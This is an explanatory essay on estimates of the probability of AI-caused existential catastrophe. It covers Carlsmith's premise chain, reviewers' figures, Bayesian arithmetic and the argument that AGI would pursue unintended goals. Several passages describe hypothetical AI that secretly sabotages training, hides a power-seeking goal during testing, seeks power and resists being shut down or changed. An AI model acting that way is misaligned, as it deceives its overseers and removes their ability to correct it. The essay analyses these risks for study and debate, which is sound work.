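# Estimates of the probability of AI doom, and what would justify a figure of 50 percent or more

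## What a p(doom) figure states

P(doom) is a person's probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, including permanent loss of control to AI. The programmer Tim Tyler appears to have used the term first, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The blogger Sean Goedecke dates its use among AI researchers to around 2010. The term reached newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known computer scientists began to warn about the technology. Published figures now range from nearly zero to 99.99 percent. Much of that spread reflects real disagreement about AI, but some of it arises because people use the term for different events, over different periods and under different assumptions.

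### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people do. The leading AI companies say they aim to build it, according to *The Problem* (2024), a position statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about AI. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. Many researchers expect it to follow AGI, since AI that can do research could work on improving AI.

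Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that their makers and users intend. A misaligned system pursues something else. This can happen without ill will, because developers may specify a goal badly or training may produce a goal they did not foresee. Takeover means that AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its will. People might survive a takeover, even in large numbers.

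Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish catastrophic from existential risks by whether humanity could recover. They call a disaster catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but civilization can eventually rebuild, as it did after the Black Death. An existential catastrophe is one from which humanity cannrecover, such as extinction or a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove, even if the regime kills few people.

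A p(doom) is a credence, meaning a degree of belief expressed as a probability. One can read a credence as the fair price of a bet. Someone with a credence of 10 percent in a claim should be equally willing to buy or sell, for $10, a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. Nobody could collect on a bet that humans will go extinct, so here the bet serves only as a scale of confidence. A person at 10 percent finds the outcome about as credible as drawing the single black ball from a bag of ten. Unlike the failure rate of a jet engine, the number is not an observed frequency, and two people can hold different credences on the same evidence without either making an arithmetical mistake.

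### Four choices behind every figure

Anyone who gives a p(doom) has decided, usually without saying so, which outcomes count as doom, by what date, under what assumptions, and how much weight to give other people's opinions.

A p(doom) figure depends on which outcome counts as doom. Some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society, as Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses "x-risk" only for extinction by AI, which is much narrower than Grey and Segerie's category. The same figure can also be reported for different outcomes. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, often gives 10 to 20 percent. TechSpot quotes him giving this as the chance that "these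 things will take over", but The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* reports it as the chance of human extinction within three decades, which excludes a takeover that leaves survivors.

The period matters because a longer one can only raise the probability of the same event. A steady risk of 1 percent a year comes to just under 10 percent over a decade and to 50 percent over 69 years. Many figures come with no date, and the dates people do give vary widely. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate covers the period up to 2070. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes several estimates. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, gave 50 percent in 2024 for "an undefined time period". Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind said "like 20 percent" in 2023 when asked about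 her own chance of dying from AI before 2100.

A figure may also be conditional on somebody building AGI, which is usually written P(doom|AGI), with the bar read as "given". An unconditional figure includes the chance that AGI never comes, or comes too late to count. For example, someone might give AGI by 2040 a 70 percent chance and think that, if it comes by then, takeover has a 25 percent chance and extinction 10 percent. Multiplying by 0.7 gives unconditional figures of 17.5 percent for takeover and 7 percent for extinction.

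| Outcome | If AGI comes by 2040 | Without assuming AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 25% | 17.5% |
| Extinction | 10% | 7% |

All four are honest answers to the question "what is your p(doom)?", and the highest is more than three times the lowest. (The unconditional figures leave out AGI that arrives after 2040, so this person's total for all time would be somewhat higher.)

Some estimates assume that human-level AI arrives, while others include the chance that it does not. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a conditional estimate of "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited living scientists, gave about 20 percent in 2023, but he allowed for an even chance that human-level AI would not arrive within a decade. Dividing his figure by a half makes it comparable with a conditional one and gives 40 percent.

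A p(doom) figure also depends on how society responds, as Yudkowsky and Soares note in their supplement. One person may have a high p(doom) because they think nothing could prevent the catastrophe, and another because they think the world could prevent it but won't. For this reason, they call a single probability "defeatist" and prefer several, each assuming a different response. MIRI's researchers expect an unprecedented catastrophe if developers build smarter-than-human AI this decade, which leaves open how likely the world is to stop developers from building it.

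The last choice is whether to take account of other people's opinions. A person can give their own impression, based on the arguments alone, or an all-things-considered view, which also gives weight to informed people who disagree. Hinton gave both in a 2024 question-and-answer session. His own impression was that the risk was above 50 percent, but he explained that he did not usually say so because others thought it was lower. Taking account of the opinions of everybody he knew brought his estimate to 10 to 20 percent.

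A p(doom) figure can state a researcher's own judgment or one adjusted for what other researchers think. Neither is more correct, but they serve different purposes, and mixing them hides disagreement. Suppose one researcher's own estimate is 50 percent and nine others each estimate 10 percent, for an average of 14 percent. If all ten defer to the group and publish 14 percent, they appear to agree, and readers never see the one dissenting estimate, which might have been worth asking about.

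### Christiano's separate numbers

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, answered several versions of the question at once in April 2023. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the figures with their parts:

| Outcome | Probability | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from AI that humans build; 7% from smarter AI that those systems build later |
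| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% additional extinction; 15% other causes, such as permanent dystopia or unwise commitments |

"Powerful" here means able to make human labor obsolete. The 46 percent is the sum of 22, 9 and 15. The sum leaves out the 11 percent for deaths in a takeover because the takeover figure already includes it.

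Christiano's p(doom) in 2023 was 20, 22 or 46 percent, depending on the meaning of doom. The 20 percent figure is the probability that most people die, and by "most" Christiano meant more than half, so it is not strictly a probability of extinction. A third of the 46 percent comes from events in which no AI seizes power and most people do not necessarily die. A commenter on the forum post objected that some futures are neither "good" nor "irreversibly messed up". The commenter's example was a dictator whom AI keeps in power for a thousand years, which would be terrible, but humanity might still recover afterwards.

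Christiano's figures assumed that people would make realistic efforts to prevent the worst. If people made no effort to avoid takeover, he put the chance that human-built AI takes over at about 50 percent, compared with the 15 percent in the table. He warned readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said that he might answer 33 percent one day and 66 percent the next.

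The mix of outcomes that a p(doom) covers can matter as much as the total. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said in 2025 that his p(doom) was about 12 percent and his probability of extinction by 2050 was at least 9 percent, so early extinction makes up about three quarters or more of his total. In Christiano's breakdown, the early death of most humans makes up less than half of the 46 percent. Although Buterin's p(doom) is far lower, the two may have similar estimates of the chance that everyone dies by 2050.

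### September 2026 and the figures since

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger's own estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He was referring to the danger from future systems, and Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that he rated the risk from existing models as low.

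Hinton and others had been giving similar numbers for years, but this time the public noticed. Coxon's post had over 110 million views within a day or so, according to Axios (*AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026), and Fortune (2026) soon reported more than 150 million. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, called senators to a briefing on AI's dangers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a post on pacing the development of frontier AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded that they wanted to pace it too (Ronacher, *P(doom)*, 2026). Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, called the term "suddenly mainstream".

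The Irish Times headline *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) put Hubinger's deadline about six years too early. Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) quotes the post accurately but a few lines later restates it as a greater than 10 percent chance "by 2030". Perhaps Hubinger's "next decade" was confused with Coxon's "end of the decade". The error is large, because a 10 percent risk spread evenly over ten years from September 2026 comes to only about 4 percent by the end of 2030.

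In October, Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave a much higher figure than Hubinger. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) gives about a 50 percent chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI, and expects human actions over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome. He does not claim the figure is precise. It reflects how many basic questions about AI safety remain open, and he does not expect researchers to settle them in time. Later that month, he made the figure conditional on somebody creating superintelligence. Since he expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, his unconditional probability is probably only slightly lower, unless governments or companies stop the work.

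Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, estimated the probability of doom at 5 to 50 percent in an October interview, "depending on the definition of doom". The range covers all kinds of scenarios in which humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal role, so part of its width comes from how doom is defined.

Christiano gave new estimates in September, on joining the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimates the "all-things-considered" risk that a rapid acceleration of AI capabilities leads to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. The estimate is 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. The 15 percent is not directly comparable with the 22 percent for takeover from 2023, which had no three-year limit, so the lower figure doesn't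 show that Christiano has become less worried. The new numbers also imply that the risk grows from 4 percent in the first year to about 6 percent in each of the next two, given that nothing has gone wrong before.

The table below gives these and other individuals' figures, with the outcome and period as each person stated them.

| Person | Date | Figure | Outcome and period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
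| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | Reported September 2026 | No number; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Doom, undefined | Scribner |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | 4%; 15% | Irreversible loss of control within one year; within three | Christiano |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | August 2026 | 10–20% | Doom; no period reported | Scribner |
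| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Scott Aaronson | October 2026 | 5–50% | Varies with the definition | Video interview |
| Geoffrey Irving | October 2026 | About 50% | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | Irving |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | 2023 | 70% | "AI doom", undefined | *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* |
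| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | 2023 | Over 80% | Doom, undefined | *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | Reported September 2026 | 99.99% | Doom, undefined | Scribner |

The table lists prominent people whom interviewers asked or who chose to speak, so it doesn't represent opinion in the field. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 5 percent. Only Hubinger and Christiano name both an outcome and a period, and they name different ones. Among those at 50 percent or more, only Irving specifies that everyone dies. Hinton told CNN in August that anybody who gives such probabilities is offering a "gut feeling".

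### Odds and the weight of evidence

Odds are easier to use than percentages when working out how far a piece of evidence should change someone's estimate. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9, and 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1.

Evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a person who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent learns that an AI system secretly sabotaged the training of its successor. This person thinks such an event had a 60 percent chance of being seen by now if AI is going to cause a catastrophe, and 30 percent if it is not. The Bayes factor is 60 divided by 30, or 2, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9, and the probability from 10 percent to 2/11,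 or about 18 percent. An alarming event that was equally likely either way has a Bayes factor of 1 and should not change the probability.

The rule also lowers the estimate when a warning sign does not appear. If the same person looks for sabotage and finds none, the factor is 40 divided by 70, and the estimate falls from 10 percent to about 6 percent. A plan to raise an estimate if a warning sign appears but leave it unchanged otherwise is inconsistent.

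Raising an estimate from 10 percent to 50 percent takes evidence with a combined factor of 9. Three independent observations with a factor of 2 each raise it only to 47 percent, and three reports of the same incident count as one observation. Going from 1 percent to 50 percent takes a factor of 99. Equal steps in percentage points can require very different amounts of evidence, and a small step near the top of the scale can require more than a large one in the middle. Moving from 20 to 70 percent takes a factor of about 9, while moving from 90 to 99 percent takes a factor of 11.

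When Hendrycks gave his figure of over 80 percent in 2023, he said that it had been about 20 percent two years earlier. His odds of doom had risen from 1 to 4 to at least 4 to 1, a factor of at least 16. Four independent observations, each twice as likely in a doomed world as in a safe one, would raise the odds 16-fold. New evidence may not account for the whole change, since people also change their minds when they find that they had misjudged an old argument.

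## Estimates made by multiplying the steps to catastrophe

One way to estimate p(doom) is to list the steps that would all have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, estimate the probability of each, and multiply. This is called a conjunctive argument. Each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened, just as P(doom|AGI) is conditional on AGI being developed.

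*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the chain of steps that most people making later estimates of this kind have followed or disputed. Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. It considers one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power that nobody intended them to have, and humanity permanently loses control to them by 2070. It leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people.

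### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith worries about what he calls APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware". These systems can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. The category is wider than AGI because an APS system need not match humans at everything.

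| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
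| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He does not defend his 65 percent forecast for the first premise in the report, and he invites readers to substitute their own. His main doubt about the second premise is that people may do the same work with collections of specialized systems that do no planning of their own.

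The third premise depends on why AI might have the wrong goals. Carlsmith thinks it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, because developers select for behavior they can measure and do not directly control the objectives behind it. But the premise concerns only the circumstances a system will actually meet, and he thinks training hard against visible power-seeking might do much to prevent it there. Testing should also reveal many problems before release, unless the system hides them, and he regards such deception as a fairly specific behavior that developers will be looking for.

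If the second and third premises are true, developers will be tempted to deploy systems that would seek power, so he puts the fourth at 65 percent. The trillion dollars of damage it requires is more than the roughly $770 billion he cites as the cost of the Chernobyl disaster. Companies have strong reasons to avoid mistakes on that scale, and smaller accidents should give them some warning. He gives the fifth premise only 40 percent because governments could still pass laws or ban some systems outright after such a disaster. He has thought least about the sixth. Rejecting it would mean expecting the AI systems to create a good future after taking control from everybody.

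Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases outside the premises, such as somebody building an APS system out of scientific curiosity. He describes the numbers as unstable, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood. When he used low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent, without giving new values for the six premises.

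### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy invited reviews of the draft, and twelve reviewers allowed it to publish their probabilities. Their overall probabilities range from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent, with a median just under 3 percent and a mean of about 17 percent. Nine reviewers gave a number for every premise. The last row of the table shows the medians from a 2023 exercise in which Good Judgment, a forecasting company, put the same questions to superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts.

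| Reviewer | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. $1 trillion damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
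| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

The highest total came from Nate Soares of MIRI, who used a shorter chain of 85, 95 and 95 percent.

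The third and fifth premises account for most of the gap between the highest and lowest estimates. Thorstad gave them 0.1 and 0.5 percent, which alone make his total 32,000 times lower than Carlsmith's. His other four answers lower it by another factor of about seven. He wanted a better argument that AI systems with many different goals would all seek power, and he doubted that humanity would lose its power permanently. At the high end, Kokotajlo and Lifland roughly doubled Carlsmith's figures for the same two premises.

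Small disagreements about individual premises can also multiply into a large difference in the total. Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, gave the same probabilities as Carlsmith for the second, third and fourth premises, but his overall probability is a tenth of Carlsmith's. He expected APS systems to arrive later, thought people could correct misbehaving AI fairly easily unless its abilities grew explosively, and suspected that AI which escaped correction might have values that were only subtly wrong, or even better than ours.

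A forecaster can also give a lower total than Carlsmith while being more worried about the technology itself. David Wallace's total was only 2 percent, mostly because he gave APS systems a 10 percent chance of being feasible by 2070. If they are feasible by then, his other answers imply about a 17 percent chance of disempowerment, while Carlsmith's imply about 8 percent. (Wallace did not answer the sixth question.)

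The superforecasters disagree with Carlsmith almost entirely about what happens after deployment. Their medians for the first three premises multiply to 42 percent, twice his figure, so they thought it more likely that developers would face a hard alignment problem. Their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5 percent, compared with his 25 percent. Part of this gap is philosophical, since they gave only a 40 percent chance that permanent disempowerment would count as an existential catastrophe, and a good record on short-range forecasts is weak evidence of good judgment on that question.

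### What the chain needs to reach 50 percent

If six steps are equally likely, each must have a probability of about 89 percent for the total to reach 50 percent, because 0.89⁶ is about 0.5. The probabilities Carlsmith gave his own premises have a geometric mean of 61 percent.

His total would have to rise almost tenfold to reach 50 percent, and making any single premise certain would not be enough. Making the third or the fifth certain raises it only to 13 percent, making both certain raises it to 32 percent, and making the fourth certain as well raises it to 49.4 percent. Somebody who accepts his figures for feasibility, incentives and the badness of disempowerment therefore cannot reach 50 percent by 2070, even if alignment is sure to fail and the resulting systems are sure to take over.

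The first two premises are the easiest to raise. By 2023 the superforecasters had already put them at 80 and 90 percent, and AI companies now build research tools and other agents that plan and carry out tasks. If both are at 95 percent, the third, fourth and fifth premises must average about 84 percent. Carlsmith put those at 40, 65 and 40 percent. Raising a premise from 40 to 84 percent takes evidence with a Bayes factor of about 8. The third and fifth premises each require evidence that strong, and the fourth requires a factor of nearly 3.

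That is a lot of evidence, though a single discovery might supply some of it for all three steps. For example, researchers might find that ordinary training reliably produces AI systems that hide a goal of gaining power. Such systems would be harder to align, more likely to do damage after release and harder to stop.

### Shorter chains

*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes Yoshua Bengio's 2023 estimate of 20 percent, which he reached in three steps. He put the chance of human-level AI within a decade at 50 percent, and the chance that people or the AI itself would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale at more than 50 percent. He gave humanity roughly even odds of holding off such attacks. If the second figure were exactly 50 percent, the product would be 12.5 percent, so it would have to be 80 percent for the product to reach 20.

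A formula from Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, shows how the middle step could be that high:

Risk = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

A means that superhuman AI that a midsize company could afford arrives within ten years. B means that somebody deliberately tells such an AI to do something catastrophic, and C means that somebody gives it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. D means that humanity protects itself with existing defenses. The part in square brackets is the probability that at least one of B and C happens. If A, B, C and D each have a 55 percent chance, that part comes to 80 percent and the whole product to 20 percent.

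Bengio multiplies as if B and C were independent. If the same carelessness leads to both, they will tend to happen together, and the chance of at least one is lower, though still at least 55 percent in this example. He also assumes that governments make no relevant change to regulation. He thinks restricting access to such AI by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability by almost the same factor.

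The blog post *The Basic Case For Doom* assigns probabilities to four steps: people build superintelligent AI (50 percent), it pursues long-term goals (60 percent), nobody manages to align it (30 percent), and it kills everyone or does something similarly bad (70 percent). The product is 6.3 percent. The first figure covers only the next decade, so the result is a ten-year estimate, although the post's conclusion concerns "the next few decades". If superintelligence were certain to arrive, the product would be 12.6 percent. If alignment were also certain to fail, it would be 42 percent. Reaching 50 percent would therefore require a higher probability that the AI pursues long-term goals or that a misaligned system causes a catastrophe.

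One commenter objected that the third step treats alignment as all or nothing. The commenter argued that engineers improve car safety bit by bit without ever "solving" it, and that any AI that sells must already be aligned to some extent. Another replied that an AI can be useful while only pretending to share its makers' goals. All these chains share a weakness, because a step that must be either true or false leaves no room for AI that is mostly aligned, or for damage that is severe but limited.

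Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, started from eleven reasons for not expecting doom that the debater Liron Shapira had collected. He gave a probability to nearly all of them, including 15 percent that AGI will not arrive by 2040, 30 percent that intelligence brings moral goodness, and 20 percent that people can align a superintelligence if it isn't aligned by default. His 50 percent chance that AI won't try to conquer the universe is the sum of the chances that it has no goals of its own (2 percent), that it is aligned by default (40 percent), and that it is misaligned but unambitious (8 percent). He combined these answers in a flowchart and got a 30.63 percent chance of doom.

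He then multiplied this figure by 0.75 because past predictions of doom have failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters put the risk very low, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments were not behaving as though they expected to die. These adjustments cut the estimate by more than nine tenths, to 2.76 percent.

Robins calls these numbers Bayes factors, but he multiplied the probability by them, and a Bayes factor should multiply the odds. Applied correctly, the factors reduce 30.63 percent to about 3.8 percent. The difference from his own result is small here, but it would be large for a higher starting figure. As one commenter noticed, his method can never give more than 9 percent, whatever starting figure the flowchart produces. With the correct arithmetic, a starting figure of 90 percent falls to 45, and one of about 92 percent falls to 50.

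The choice of factors matters more than the mistake. The factors are based on what other people think, so the 2.76 percent is an all-things-considered view, and the 30.63 percent is closer to Robins's own impression. The evidence for the 0.6 has weakened since 2025, now that the head of alignment science at Anthropic has publicly put the risk of extinction above 10 percent.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

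Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks such chains encourage a mistake he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". He argues that a forecaster can make almost any event look improbable by dividing the path to it into enough steps. Carlsmith takes this seriously and lists several ways it could happen.

People may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability. If a forecaster never gives a step more than 80 percent, the final estimate cannot exceed 51 percent with three steps, 26 percent with six or 11 percent with ten, however strong the evidence. The forecaster may not notice that adding steps lowers this limit.

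People may also fail to imagine that the earlier steps have happened, and so treat later steps as independent of them. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is hard to control, and that each of three steps to catastrophe has a 90 percent chance if it is hard and a 10 percent chance if it is easy. Each step viewed separately has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 percent. The true probability is 36.5 percent. If the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, so the second step has an 82 percent chance. If the second also happens, the third has an 89 percent chance.

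Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, makes a similar point about models in which humanity is doomed only if several layers of protection all fail. Someone who has no idea whether each layer will hold, and so gives each one even odds and multiplies, will underestimate the probability of doom because the layers are related.

Finally, the conclusion may be true even if one of the premises is false. Carlsmith accepts this and treats his overall estimate as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI.

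Carlsmith replies that some outcomes really do require many things to happen, that a forecaster who estimates the conclusion directly can overlook them, and that finding a bias in one method does not make another method better. As a check, he rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He also reworded it as a list of ways things could go well. The check is weak, as he admits, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

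A commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* objected that an estimate of 5 percent means 95 percent confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070. The commenter found this far too confident, and expected catastrophe unless something surprisingly good happened. Soares likewise prefers to ask how many things must go right for humanity to survive.

A better test is to ask the same people for both the probability of each step and the overall probability. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44 percent, but his overall estimate was 65 percent. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2 percent, but their median for the whole argument was 1 percent, though medians need not multiply exactly even when every forecaster is consistent. Lifland's answers multiply to exactly the 30 percent he gave overall.

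In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Alex Bates reports a larger comparison. He asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probabilities of six steps similar to Carlsmith's, assuming somebody invents AGI, and also asked them directly for the probability that out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe. The direct answers averaged 23.2 percent, and the average answers to the steps multiply to 18.7 percent. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1 and 29.6 percent. Multiplying lowered the estimate by a fifth to a quarter. It may have made the estimate too low, or the direct answers may have been too high, but either way the gap is much too small to explain the difference between 5 and 50 percent.

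### Distributions in place of single numbers

Bates collected these answers for an entry in a contest on AI forecasts. He argued that multiplying single numbers hides how uncertain each one is, and borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to estimate how likely we are to be alone in the universe. For each step, a computer picks one respondent's answer at random, and it then multiplies the chosen answers together. Bates ran this process 5,000 times and treated each result as a possible world with its own level of risk.

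The risk was below 3 percent in about 51 percent of the simulated worlds, so the median was just under 3 percent. The simple mean was much higher, at around 15 to 19 percent, because about 5 percent of the worlds had a risk of 50 percent or more. The headline figure was 1.6 percent, the geometric mean, which is calculated by multiplying all 5,000 results together and taking the 5,000th root.

The median falls so far below the mean because one low probability in a chain keeps the whole product low. Four steps at 60 percent and one at 10 percent multiply to about 1.3 percent. Adding a sixth step that is certain leaves the total at 1.3 percent, since no probability can exceed 100 percent to make up for the low one. A world is therefore dangerous only if every step has a high probability.

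Suppose each of six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 90 or 30 percent, an average of 60 percent. If the probabilities are drawn independently, the mean of their product equals the product of their means, which is 0.6 to the sixth power, or 4.7 percent. Using distributions instead of single probabilities therefore doesn't change the mean. The median case has three high probabilities and three low ones, which gives a risk of 2 percent. This lower figure comes entirely from reporting the median instead of the mean.

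The mean is the right summary for a p(doom). If a person thinks they are equally likely to be living in a world with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe or one with a 49 percent risk, their average risk is 25 percent, so the fair price of a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe is $25. The geometric mean is 7 percent, and anybody who sold tickets at $7 would expect to lose money. In the forum discussion of the essay *Dissolving AI Risk*, a member of the foundation that ran the contest asked what meaning of probability would justify a geometric mean over worlds. Another commenter answered that there are decent arguments for taking the geometric mean of odds when combining forecasts from equally informed people. That method combines the complete forecasts of people who disagree, and it doesn't apply to how one person should bet when unsure which world is real.

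The distribution is still useful for deciding what to find out. If Bates's simulated worlds were a fair picture of our uncertainty, learning that our world is not in the low-risk half would raise the estimate to about a third. He found that the most informative question was whether AI could grow powerful enough to disempower humanity. This was also the only step on which his experts and non-experts differed much. The experts put the probability at 76 percent on average, and the non-experts at roughly even odds.

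But the simulated worlds mix the answers of people who disagree. People who think alignment is hard often also think a misaligned AI would be hard to contain, and Bates acknowledges that his method is "incredibly brittle" when steps are correlated in this way. For the nine reviewers who answered all six of Carlsmith's questions, multiplying each reviewer's own answers and averaging the results gives a risk of 11 percent. Shuffling the answers among the reviewers first, as in the simulation, lowers the average to less than 6 percent.

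## The argument that AGI would pursue the wrong goals by default

Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed most about whether safe AI would be hard to build and whether people could stop AI that turned out to be unsafe. Many of those with the highest p(doom) think safe AI would be hard to build. They expect a superintelligence built with roughly today's methods to have dangerous goals by default, and they think nobody yet knows how to prevent this. This is the main reason MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not soon intervene.

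The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter titled "Is the default outcome doom?" Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, expanded it in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), which has 43 points, many of them about why training would fail to produce the goals that developers want. His colleague Rob Bensinger cut the case down to ten points in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), and was also the main writer of *The Problem*. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes the case to the general public. The versions differ in emphasis but share most of these premises:

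1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.
2. A superintelligent AI will pursue long-term goals persistently.
3. Most such goals give an AI reason to gain power and to avoid being shut down or changed.
4. Training selects for behavior and leaves open which goal lies behind it, so the AI will probably have a goal that nobody intended.
5. A superintelligence that pursued an unintended goal would leave little of what people value.
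6. Good behavior in weaker systems does not show that stronger ones will be safe.

### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom called the first premise the orthogonality thesis, because it treats intelligence and goals as independent dimensions. The chess program Stockfish plays far better than any human, but making it stronger would not make it go easy on a beginner. An AI could know everything philosophers have written about ethics and act on none of it, just as a fraudster can understand honesty and still deceive people.

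Some philosophers believe that anyone who fully understood what is right would be moved to do it, and Robins gave a 30 percent chance to the idea that intelligence brings moral goodness. The existence of intelligent but cruel people is evidence against this, though perhaps none of them is intelligent enough to fully understand what is right. Even if the orthogonality thesis is true, very little follows from it, because it is a claim about which minds are possible, and a superintelligence with excellent goals is as possible as one with terrible goals.

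The psychologist Steven Pinker accepts that intelligence and goals are separate but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", so he saw no reason to expect a very intelligent machine to want to rule anybody.

In September 2026 this view led to a dispute between Pinker and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who has put the probability of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that debates reward clever put-downs over accuracy, and stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". His first example was the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that uses up everything, including human bodies, to make paperclips. He also objected to treating intelligence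 as a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

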